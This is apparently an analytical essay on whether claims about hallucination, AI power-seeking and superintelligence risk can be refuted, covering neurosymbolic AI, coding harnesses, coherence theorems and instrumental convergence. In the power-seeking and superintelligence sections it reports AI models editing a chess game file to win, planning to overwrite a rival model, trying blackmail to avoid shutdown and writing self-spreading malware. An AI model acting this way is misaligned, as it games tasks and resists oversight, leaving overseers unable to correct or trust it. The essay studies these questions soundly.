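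A critic who believes that LLMs can't be useful without hallucinating could still test that belief against figures like these. The critic would have to specify a set of questions, a minimum share of correct answers and a maximum share of wrong ones, and predict that no LLM will meet both thresholds.

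## Whether a language model with tools is still a language model

Xu and colleagues exempted models that can draw on outside knowledge from their theorem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a broader claim with a similar exemption. He holds that unreliability is inherent in "pure" LLMs and that reliable AI will need conventional programs alongside them. AI companies now surround their models with such programs, and their products have improved a great deal. Marcus takes this as proof that he was right, but some of his critics think he has lost the argument and won't admit it.

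### From the 2018 paper to Claude Code

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus describes an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, but showed them only even numbers. The networks got some new even numbers right but every odd number wrong, returning 14 for 15, for example. Marcus argues that later networks also do well close to their training examples and fail further away. An ordinary program that returns its input works for any number.

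Marcus called neural networks one tool among many and proposed combining them with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols, as algebra, logic and computer programs do. This combination is called *neurosymbolic AI*. The neural part learns from examples, and the symbolic part applies rules to cases the examples didn't cover.

The claim about inherent risk is plainest in Marcus's July 2024 essay *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. He wrote that the worst failings of generative AI concern reliability and can never be solved, "given their inherent nature", because an LLM only predicts the next word and has no way to check its own work. He concluded that people could either give up LLMs or use them as components of larger systems.

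A year later Marcus wrote that companies had taken the second option. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025) discussed OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which could write and run Python programs. Running a program is symbolic processing, so he counted the combination of model and code as neurosymbolic. xAI's own charts showed Grok 4 scoring much higher with tools than without them on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge.

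On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming agent, Claude Code. The code was the *harness* (or scaffold), the program that feeds information to a model, carries out the actions it requests and limits what it can do. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that the leak ran to more than 500,000 lines and did not include the model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus wrote that Claude Code was "NOT a pure LLM". He pointed to the file print.ts, which he described as largely one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling (training larger models on more data).

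### Surrender or vindication?

"Looks like a surrender to me," one commenter wrote in *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an online discussion of the 2025 essay. The commenter added that if giving an LLM a Python interpreter is a win for Marcus, then the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. The charge is that Marcus assigns credit so that no result can count against him, blaming the LLM when a language-model product fails and crediting whatever isn't the LLM when it succeeds.

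Marcus's own writing gives the charge some support. In the 2024 essay, he listed GPT-4 and SearchGPT, a system that searches the web, among the LLMs that kept making things up. In 2025 he wrote that GPT-4 "probably wasn't" a pure LLM, because he suspected its safety measures included symbolic filters.

He has also classified reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in two ways. After Apple researchers reported that these models failed on puzzles, Marcus called them the newest variant of LLMs in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. But in the essay on o3 and Grok 4, he said that they borrow from classic symbolic AI because they search through several solutions and combine the results. When Anthropic's model Mythos did very well on a specialised benchmark in May 2026, Marcus posted that it was "probably neurosymbolic" and so counted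 as a victory. The "probably" suggests that he credited the neurosymbolic approach before he knew how the system worked.

Marcus replies that he asked for hybrids all along. In another post that month, he wrote that the companies' use of harnesses vindicates what he has argued for 30 years, and that he doesn't see it as a failure on their part. His earlier writing supports this. One of his examples of symbol manipulation in the 2018 paper is a line of code that performs an action if one variable is greater than another, and print.ts is full of instructions like that.

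Prominent researchers disagreed with him. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that building hybrids was like adding electricity to a petrol engine when one could make an electric car. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, was still telling Nature, in an article carried by Scientific American, that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

### Where the boundary runs

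Marcus does well on the timing question, since he distinguished neural networks alone from hybrids at least seven years before he wrote about o3. He also passes the independence question, because an engineer can find out whether a product runs Python without knowing how often it makes mistakes. Claude Code's success is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that pure LLMs are unreliable, and Marcus did not have to redefine a word to say so.

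It is unclear how much conventional code makes a system a hybrid. In a post defending his 2022 essay on the limits of scaling, Marcus counted harnesses written in ordinary code as symbolic tools, along with code interpreters. But every LLM needs some ordinary code around it. GPT-2, his own example of a pure LLM, produces one fragment of text at a time, and a conventional program has to select each fragment and feed it back in. If any loop or IF-THEN rule makes a system a hybrid, no LLM that ever wrote a sentence was pure. "All pure LLMs are unreliable" would then be true only because there would be no pure LLMs to serve as counterexamples.

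We could avoid this with a narrower definition that counts a system as a hybrid only if it has tools that calculate, look things up or check answers. Many real systems would then not be hybrids, including LLMs that people can test.

Marcus's critics also have to specify whether they mean an LLM by itself or a product built around one. Suppose a critic says that unreliability is merely operational because a good harness can fix it. If the critic means the product, Marcus agrees and has been recommending that fix for years. If the critic means the LLM by itself, adding a harness doesn't fix it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which systems the word "unreliable" applies to, and someone deciding whether to buy Claude Code doesn't need to settle that.

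His explanation of Claude Code's success, by contrast, can't be settled by definition. Finding out whether the success comes from the model or from the code around it requires running the same model with different code, and different models with the same code.

### Swapping the harness and keeping the model

METR, which evaluates AI systems, made one such comparison two months before Marcus's essay on Claude Code. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares harnesses by the model's *time horizon* in each, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 worked either in Claude Code or in ReAct, a very simple harness in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples,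 about what one would expect if the harness made no difference. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, which beat METR's general-purpose harness in only 14.5% of samples.

ReAct is also conventional code that gives the model tools, so Marcus could call both arrangements neurosymbolic. But if the elaborate code in print.ts were the reason for Claude Code's success, we would expect it to beat a simple loop like ReAct. METR notes, however, that people normally use Claude Code interactively, while in these tests the model worked alone.

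In other comparisons, the harness matters more. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same models in several harnesses. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After they allowed for cost and differences between benchmarks, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, but some harnesses made particular models perform worse. The baseline harness already let models write Python, so these figures don't show how an LLM does with no tools. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly reports that changing the harness altered the computing needed per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but the share of tasks solved by at most 8 percentage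 points.

The largest effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize foundation runs every model in the same minimal harness. Since September 2026, it has also run each model in a harness adapted to the memory features its developer designed for it. The table gives scores for the same model at the same effort setting. The first row comes from OpenAI's own test on the public games, and the others from ARC Prize.

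| | Minimal harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** (July 2026) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** (September) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** (November) | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** (November) | 63.9% | 99.1% |

These gains are weaker evidence for Marcus than they seem. The adapted harness's code mattered a great deal, but mainly because it let the model remember its own thinking, which is not the kind of rule-based reasoning that Marcus said neural networks lack. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning, summarised the old moves and added no tools. It concluded that much of the model's confusion was "not inherent to the model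 itself". OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gain from the same two changes.

Better models mattered at least as much. According to Infobae, the best score in the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. That doesn't show that scaling caused the improvement either, because developers change much more than size between models.

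Marcus's case is stronger on reliability, which was his original subject. In August 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to give its answers in an exact format every time. Infobae reports that training alone got it to 93% on OpenAI's test, and that adding a programmed rule that blocked any other format brought it to 100%. A similar rule can stop a customer-service agent from refunding more than $500, whatever the model outputs. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says that his team deletes unnecessary harness code with each new model, and that most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks.

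Mathematicians use conventional programs for the same purpose. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Claude, in about 17 million lines of code that no human could check. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that people can trust the proof because Lean, a rule-based checker, checked it.

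But finding proofs has turned out to depend less on symbolic tools than Marcus's 2024 essay suggested. The essay praised two hybrid systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which had just solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental LLM had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, writing in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. Solving five of six problems doesn't make the model reliable, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that LLMs "literally don't" reason through problems.

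### Is a model trained by trial and reward still pure?

Someone could defend that statement by saying that OpenAI's Olympiad model was not a pure LLM. Besides learning to predict text, it went through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. This changes the numbers inside the neural network but adds no program to it, and the result still produces text. During training, though, a conventional program may have decided which answers earned the reward.

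Marcus had not settled this beforehand. In the 2018 paper he challenged the field to build systems that learn new games by using what they learned from others, and he wrote that DeepMind's Atari player would not qualify. That player was a neural network trained by trial and reward, so he evidently didn't think such training was enough to overcome the limits he was describing. In the essay on o3 and Grok 4 he says that his 2022 argument was about scaling "as it was then defined", meaning more data and computing in pretraining. So he can fairly say that reinforcement learning is not scaling in that sense, but a model can be a pure LLM without having been made by scaling alone. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, from February 2026, he again counted reasoning models among the LLMs when he described their errors.

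ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines "Base LLMs" as models that answer in a single pass without extended reasoning. This definition depends on how a model runs, not on how its developer trained it.

So a critic who now excludes models trained by reward is adopting a new definition after the Olympiad result. The definition is usable, because developers know how they trained their models and the claim "LLMs with only pretraining cannot reason" can be tested. But that claim differs from the one Marcus made in 2024 about ChatGPT, which had gone through reinforcement learning from human ratings before its release.

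Marcus has also made a prediction that anyone can check by running a benchmark, without deciding whether the system is a pure LLM. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he objected that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time and asked for results at 95% or 99%. He then predicted that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs.

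## Power-seeking: whether a system without it counts as an agent

People who argue about power-seeking disagree about which systems are agents, much as Marcus and his critics disagree about which systems are language models. Since 2008, several researchers have argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI agent a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off. If someone points to a capable system that does neither, a defender of this argument may reply that it isn't really an agent, or that somebody will soon turn it into one.

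### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains that the robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off, even if nobody has given it a fear of death, because it can't play chess once it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, even without a love of money, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach.

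An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as people file tax returns to stay out of trouble. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this *instrumental convergence*. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, clearer thinking, better technology and more resources. He combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent that cared only about calculating the digits of pi could then have a reason to turn the planet into computers and remove anyone who might interfere. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use similar reasoning to argue that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction.

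Bostrom limits the thesis in several ways. The reason to survive applies to agents whose goals extend into the future. An agent without technology that makes resources easy to acquire may find that more of them aren't worth the effort, and rivals of similar power complicate its choices in ways he says nobody yet fully understands. His claim is also about what many agents are likely to do, so refuting it requires showing that agents without these goals are common, and a single example isn't enough.

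### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

Omohundro defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he claims that power-seeking is inherent only by default. A sufficiently advanced system that showed no such drive, even though nobody had done anything to prevent it, would refute him.

Omohundro can fairly exclude chess programs as counterexamples, even though they have beaten the best human players for decades and none has resisted being switched off. In the talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal, and his argument assumed some ability to predict the effects of those actions. An ordinary chess engine predicts only what happens on the board. Omohundro gave the definition at the outset, and a programmer can confirm from the code what the engine predicts without asking whether it resists shutdown.

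The words "sufficiently advanced" are harder to defend because he set no threshold. If a defender can dismiss every well-behaved system as too weak, no system can count against the claim. "Counteracted" has a similar problem. Developers train today's chatbots on human ratings, give them written instructions and restrict what they can do. When a chatbot lets people switch it off, a defender can credit any of these measures, including those taken for other reasons. Both terms need a definition before anyone looks at how a system behaves.

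Omohundro also seems to doubt that the drive to self-improve can be counteracted. In the talk, he called it "a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves, because an intelligent machine would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. That is a stronger claim than one about what systems do by default, and one capable system that its developers had reliably kept from modifying itself would refute it. For the other drives he recommends careful design, which would make little sense if no design could succeed.

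*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) argues that an agent that aims to play good chess, and can't play while it is off, should try to stay on. The argument needs one more condition, because an agent that expects to be scrapped for resisting shutdown will play more chess if it cooperates. Even with that condition added, the argument only covers what follows from having such a goal, so it can't tell us which systems have one.

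*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, makes the opposite claim, that such behaviour in a chess program is impossible by definition. Defining a chess program as something that only produces legal moves doesn't help predict what a system will do when somebody asks it to win at chess. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told language models with access to a computer to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position. A sceptic who replied that o1-preview was therefore not a true chess program would be committing the "no true Scotsman" fallacy again.

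### Why everything maximises something

Omohundro uses an idea from economics to argue that very different systems will end up behaving alike. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent maximises *expected utility* if it always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If an agent instead prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles, using up fuel to return to where it started. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would find and remove every such flaw, until it behaved as if it maximised expected utility. Arguments of this type are called *coherence arguments*.

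Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Imagine a machine that prints "yes" once a minute, whatever happens around it. After two minutes, someone unplugs it. We can now write a utility function that gives 1 to what actually happened and 0 to everything else:

| Possible history | Utility |
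|---|---|
| Prints "yes" twice, and someone unplugs it | 1 |
| Prints "yes" twice, pushes the hand away and prints "yes" again | 0 |
| Prints "no" twice, and someone unplugs it | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The machine got the highest possible score. We could also write a function that gives the highest score to a machine that prints random words, or to a brick. Shah's version gives a point at every step for doing whatever the system's program would do in that situation, so we can write it before the system has done anything.

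In symbols, the claim is that for every system *x* there is a utility function *U* that *x* maximises:

∀x ∃U (x maximises U)

The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it does in Xu and colleagues' theorem about hallucination, because a different utility function can be chosen for each system. "Every real agent maximises a utility function" is therefore true only because everything maximises some utility function, whether or not it is an agent.

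The claim also gives no reason to expect power-seeking. Under the function in the table, the machine did best by letting someone unplug it and would have lost its only point by pushing the hand away. A different machine might choose its actions to print as many yeses as possible, which would give it a reason to guard its plug. The two could behave identically until someone reached for the plug. The mathematics applies equally to both machines, although the second is the kind people worry about.

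Shah argues only against the inference from "this system is intelligent" to "this system pursues goals". He treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, agrees that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

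### Limiting what the function can value

The claim becomes informative if we restrict the utility function. *A simple toy coherence theorem* restricts it to assigning value only to the state of the world at some final time. Suppose that a robot can move freely between a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom, but always stays where it is. When it starts in the kitchen, it stays there although it could have gone to the hall, so the kitchen must have at least as much value as the hall. When it starts in the hall, it stays there too, so the hall must have at least as much value as the kitchen. The two must therefore have equal value, and the same reasoning applies to the bedroom. The only utility function that fits the robot's behaviour gives every room the same value, and that function would fit any other behaviour too.

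The claim that every advanced AI maximises a utility function that ranks some final states above others is therefore falsifiable. The motionless robot doesn't fit that description, and an advanced system that didn't fit it either would refute the claim. But the claim stays falsifiable only while the utility function is restricted to final states. If a defender responds to such a system by saying that it must value something about the route it took, the function can again value anything, and the claim excludes nothing.

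It is less clear why an AI would care only about final states. A chess player who refuses to cheat cares how she wins as well as whether she does. Defenders can answer that training makes an AI care only about final states. When developers reward a model for results, behaviour that goes in circles earns less reward, so training weakens it. This is a good reason to expect models trained this way to care about outcomes. But the argument depends on how developers train their models and what the models learn, and theorems about utility can't establish either.

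Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restores content differently, by looking inside the system. She imagines a couple in each of two parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the argument is over. Likewise, a creature twitching on the ground counts as coherent if twitching is exactly what it wants. But if its preferences conflict and it can change itself, it has a reason to resolve the conflict, and its behaviour will change.

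Grace thinks the pressure toward coherence will usually make systems more goal-directed, because consistent systems waste less effort and few would end up simply wanting to twitch. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Her claim is testable if researchers can measure a system's preferences separately from the behaviour those preferences are meant to explain. Otherwise, a defender could explain any change in behaviour by saying that the system had resolved a conflict, and any lack of change by saying that it was already content.

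### An egg, a wedding album and a dollar

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes an earlier step. Writers on AI safety often say that theorems prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four conditions. It doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating them.

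Thornley focuses on a condition called *completeness*. For any two options, a complete agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. We can detect indifference by adding a dollar to one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets the extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If so, she has a *preferential gap*, and no utility function fits her preferences, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, she would prefer the egg with the extra dollar.

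Such a person seems open to exploitation. Suppose she has the egg and the dollar, and a trader offers her the album for them. She has no preference, so she may accept. The trader then offers the egg without the dollar for the album, and she may accept that too, which leaves her with the egg but a dollar poorer. Thornley's answer is a rule that she never choose something worse than an option she has already turned down. She has already given up the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. If her preferences aren't circular and she knows which trades are coming, the rule protects her from every trap of this kind and never makes her act against a preference. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, makes the general claim more precise and proves that it is false.

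Thornley says that some agents don't maximise expected utility, while Shah says that everything does. Both are right, because Shah lets the utility function value entire histories and Thornley keeps the options fixed as eggs, albums and dollars. So the claim that "all capable agents maximise expected utility" is trivial if entire histories count as outcomes, and open to Thornley's counterexample if only the items themselves do.

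One possible reply is that the rule makes her behave as if she had no gap, since anyone who watched these trades would think she preferred the album. But the next day she might keep the egg and the dollar, which an agent with a real preference for the album would not do.

Thornley has since proposed using preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist shutdown. Such an agent would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, so it wouldn't sacrifice anything to change when people switch it off. It would still prefer to do its job well for however long it ran. He and colleagues have trained small agents in simple simulated grids to behave roughly like this. If the method worked for powerful agents, it would refute the claim that all of them resist shutdown, but not Omohundro's claim about defaults, since the developers would have deliberately counteracted the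 drive.

Coherence does not guarantee safety either. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training models to obey the conditions in such theorems, but warns that a model can satisfy every condition and still pursue misaligned objectives.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alexander Turner, Shah and colleagues put a number on "almost any goal" in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a very simple case, a machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If a goal is a ranking of these four states, there are 24 possible goals, and in 18 of them the top state is one the machine can reach only by staying on. So three quarters of the goals favour staying on, though none gives survival any special value.

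Turner and colleagues prove a general version. When one action leaves an agent with more options than another, in a sense they define exactly, the best strategy for most goals is to take the first action. Being switched off usually leaves few options, so most goals favour avoiding it. This version of instrumental convergence can fail to apply to a particular system, because it assumes that the agent follows the best possible strategy in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. The share of goals that favour staying on also depends on how the world is arranged. If the machine could choose among five final states to leave behind when it shut down, and still only three by staying on, five goals in eight would favour shutting down.

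The proof gives equal weight to every way of assigning the values, but developers don't choose goals at random, and training doesn't reliably produce the best strategy for any goal. If developers could reliably give the machine one of the six goals that favour shutdown, the other 18 wouldn't matter. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) later extended the result to some decision-makers that don't follow the best strategy, but applying a result about most possible goals to the goals that training produces still requires evidence about training.

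In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how much follows if we know nothing about an AI's desires and treat them as random. He finds that rational choice favours three kinds of action: keeping more choices open for later, much as in Turner's result; preserving one's present desires, as Bostrom predicted; and leaving less to chance. Leaving less to chance is favoured because a gamble's expected utility is an average of good and bad outcomes, so it is seldom the highest on offer, while an option with a certain outcome can have any value.

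Gallow finds no such general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. In a single choice between two certain outcomes, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one outcome is the agent's destruction. They tend to favour survival only if it leaves the agent more to choose from later, and how strongly they do so depends on the case. He concludes that such biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

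Both results concern what an agent would do given its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it, a chess robot that already wins almost every game has little to gain from robbing a bank.

In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that the force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. They suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about an AI's circumstances. If people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, a desire to survive is more likely to lead to conflict. They also cite tests in which one model planned to overwrite a competitor with a copy of itself and a Claude model tried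 to blackmail its supervisor to avoid shutdown. These results show that AI systems can behave this way, but not that almost any goal would lead them to. Testing that would require giving models many different goals and recording how often the behavior appears.

In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that they will, but thinks it may predict little because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

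### Services and scientists

Some researchers propose capable systems that would have no long-term goals to protect. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop better ones. Together they could surpass people at every task without any of them having to pursue a plan for the world.

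In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. People could use it for research or to check on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a conventional program would block the action if that probability was too high.

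These proposals don't yet refute a claim about very advanced AI. Translation programs don't seek power, but nobody thinks they are advanced enough to test the claim, and Bengio and colleagues were describing a research plan. If somebody builds a Scientist AI that does excellent research and never tries to gain resources or prevent shutdown, a defender of the claim could say that it isn't a real agent.

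Bengio and colleagues would agree that a Scientist AI is not an agent, since they call the design non-agentic. Whether it is still a counterexample to the claim that AI systems seek power depends on the claim's scope. Bostrom's thesis concerns agents, so a Scientist AI would not be a counterexample to it. Omohundro wrote of systems "of any design", although his argument is about systems that seek goals. Someone who made the broader claim and now wants to restrict it to agents should say so, because if only agents seek power, a government could avoid power-seeking by allowing Scientist AIs and banning agents.

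The defender also needs a definition of "agent" that others can apply. One usable definition is "a system that chooses actions by predicting whether they will bring about a result", because engineers can sometimes tell from a system's design and training whether it works that way. Defining an agent as "a system that protects its ability to reach its goals" would not work, because that includes the behaviour in dispute. It would also exclude Thornley's shutdownable agents if they worked as intended.

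A defender could instead argue that power-seeking is inseparable from usefulness. A Scientist AI might answer questions about logistics very well and still be unable to run a shipping company. As with any claim that a risk is inseparable from a function, the defender would have to name beforehand the jobs that a system without power-seeking could not do.

### Will somebody turn them into agents?

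The other answer, that people will turn such systems into agents, is a prediction about developers and customers and doesn't depend on a definition. The writer Gwern Branwen argued for it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expects agents to beat systems that only give advice, because they act faster than people can and learn more by choosing what to try. Drexler instead expected agents to offer little that services couldn't provide.

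Turning a question-answering system into an agent can be as simple as adding a loop like the one in ReAct. Developers have turned text predictors into agents such as Claude Code, and customers pay for them, so the evidence so far supports Branwen's prediction. But a coding agent that finishes a task and stops also resembles one of Drexler's bounded services, so its success doesn't show that customers need systems with open-ended goals.

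To be useful, the prediction needs a deadline and a definition of conversion. For example, one could predict that within two years of the first Scientist AI that matches human researchers, some company will sell it inside a loop that carries out its suggestions. That the resulting agent would seek power is a separate prediction, and someone would have to test the agent to check it.

If both predictions came true, the danger would still be operational in the sense used here, since it would come from what people did with the system. It could be large, because a developer who keeps a Scientist AI safe in one laboratory can't stop another company from adding the loop. Laws or access controls might reduce the danger more than a better design would.

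### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, find a shift of meaning in a different word, "intelligence". The usual argument for existential risk has two premises. One is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

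Müller and Cannon argue that the premise about losing control requires general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. This includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion follows only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises. They argue that at least one premise is then false, because a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be able to reflect on its goal of making paperclips.

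In 2012 Bostrom explicitly defined intelligence as something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He chose this definition because he wanted to know what systems would do, and he warned that a system could fall short of full rationality and still be very powerful. A defender can therefore use this instrumental meaning in both premises. The premise about control then claims that enough skill at planning, persuasion and engineering would let a machine escape control, whether or not it ever evaluated whether its goal was worthwhile. That claim may be false, but the argument no longer depends on an ambiguity in "intelligence".

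A defender can also accept that a superintelligent machine would reflect on its goals, but deny that reflection would change them. People often understand an argument against what they are doing and carry on anyway. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man could know that others find this absurd and still plan skilfully to move all his pain to Tuesdays.

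Defenders of Müller and Cannon could respond that a machine that keeps a foolish goal after reflection isn't generally intelligent. "No generally intelligent machine keeps a foolish goal" would then be true by definition, but it wouldn't rule out danger from a machine that was merely very good at achieving its goals. Müller and Cannon don't claim to rule this out, and they accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly. Researchers could still test their suggestion that greater intelligence brings better goals, even without settling what "intelligence" means. They could give a series of increasingly capable models the same pointless or harmful goals, let the models reflect on those goals, and count how often each model abandons them.

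## Superintelligence: whether well-behaved present systems count as evidence

Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, arguing that if developers use anything like present methods to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), it will have goals that humanity can't survive. Nobody has built one yet. Existing AI systems are helpful most of the time, and people disagree about whether that counts against the claim.

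### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train a language model by adjusting the numbers in a neural network until its behaviour scores well. They don't write in its goals, and they have little insight into what those goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors desires that led them to have children. After people invented birth control, they still had those desires but had far fewer children. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI's drives to match its developers' wishes only in conditions like those of its training.

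They don't expect the AI to be malicious. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that it would pursue something that looks pointless to us and cause our extinction as a side effect. Soares gave the reason on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die. This step relies on instrumental convergence.

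They also argue that engineers will get only one try. While an AI is too weak to resist correction, people can test it and fix what goes wrong. Once it is strong enough to kill everyone, a single failure is final. Engineers therefore have to develop their methods on weak AIs and get them to work the first time on a strong one.

### Why helpful chatbots don't reassure them

In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's AIs are helpful to most users. But they distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one whose strange drives happen to make it helpful in ordinary conditions. Both would be pleasant in ordinary conversations, so we can't tell from those which kind we have. An AI's own assurances don't help much either, because its developers trained it until it gave them. They add that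 a model can play a character, such as a grizzled sea captain, without becoming that character.

Yudkowsky and Soares look instead at how AIs behave in unusual situations. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models were willing to let a person die rather than accept an update. xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT has encouraged users' delusions, although it can explain why doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts.

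So they treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. That can be reasonable. Suppose that a certain test makes an AI with strange goals misbehave 10% of the time and a truly friendly AI 1% of the time. After each result, we multiply the odds that the AI has strange goals by:

P(result | strange goals) / P(result | friendly)

The odds rise tenfold (0.10/0.01) if the AI misbehaves, but fall by only about 9% (0.90/0.99) if it behaves well. These reductions compound, so a hundred independent tests without misbehaviour would divide the odds by about 14,000.

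Real tests are not independent. An AI that recognises one test may recognise them all, and an AI that behaves well because it is too weak to gain from misbehaving will behave well every time. In the extreme case, an AI with strange goals would be just as likely as a friendly one to pass every test, so neither good nor bad behaviour on those tests would help us tell them apart. If blackmail by Claude Opus 4 supports the theory, a later model's refusal to blackmail anyone in the same situation must count against it, at least a little.

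### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

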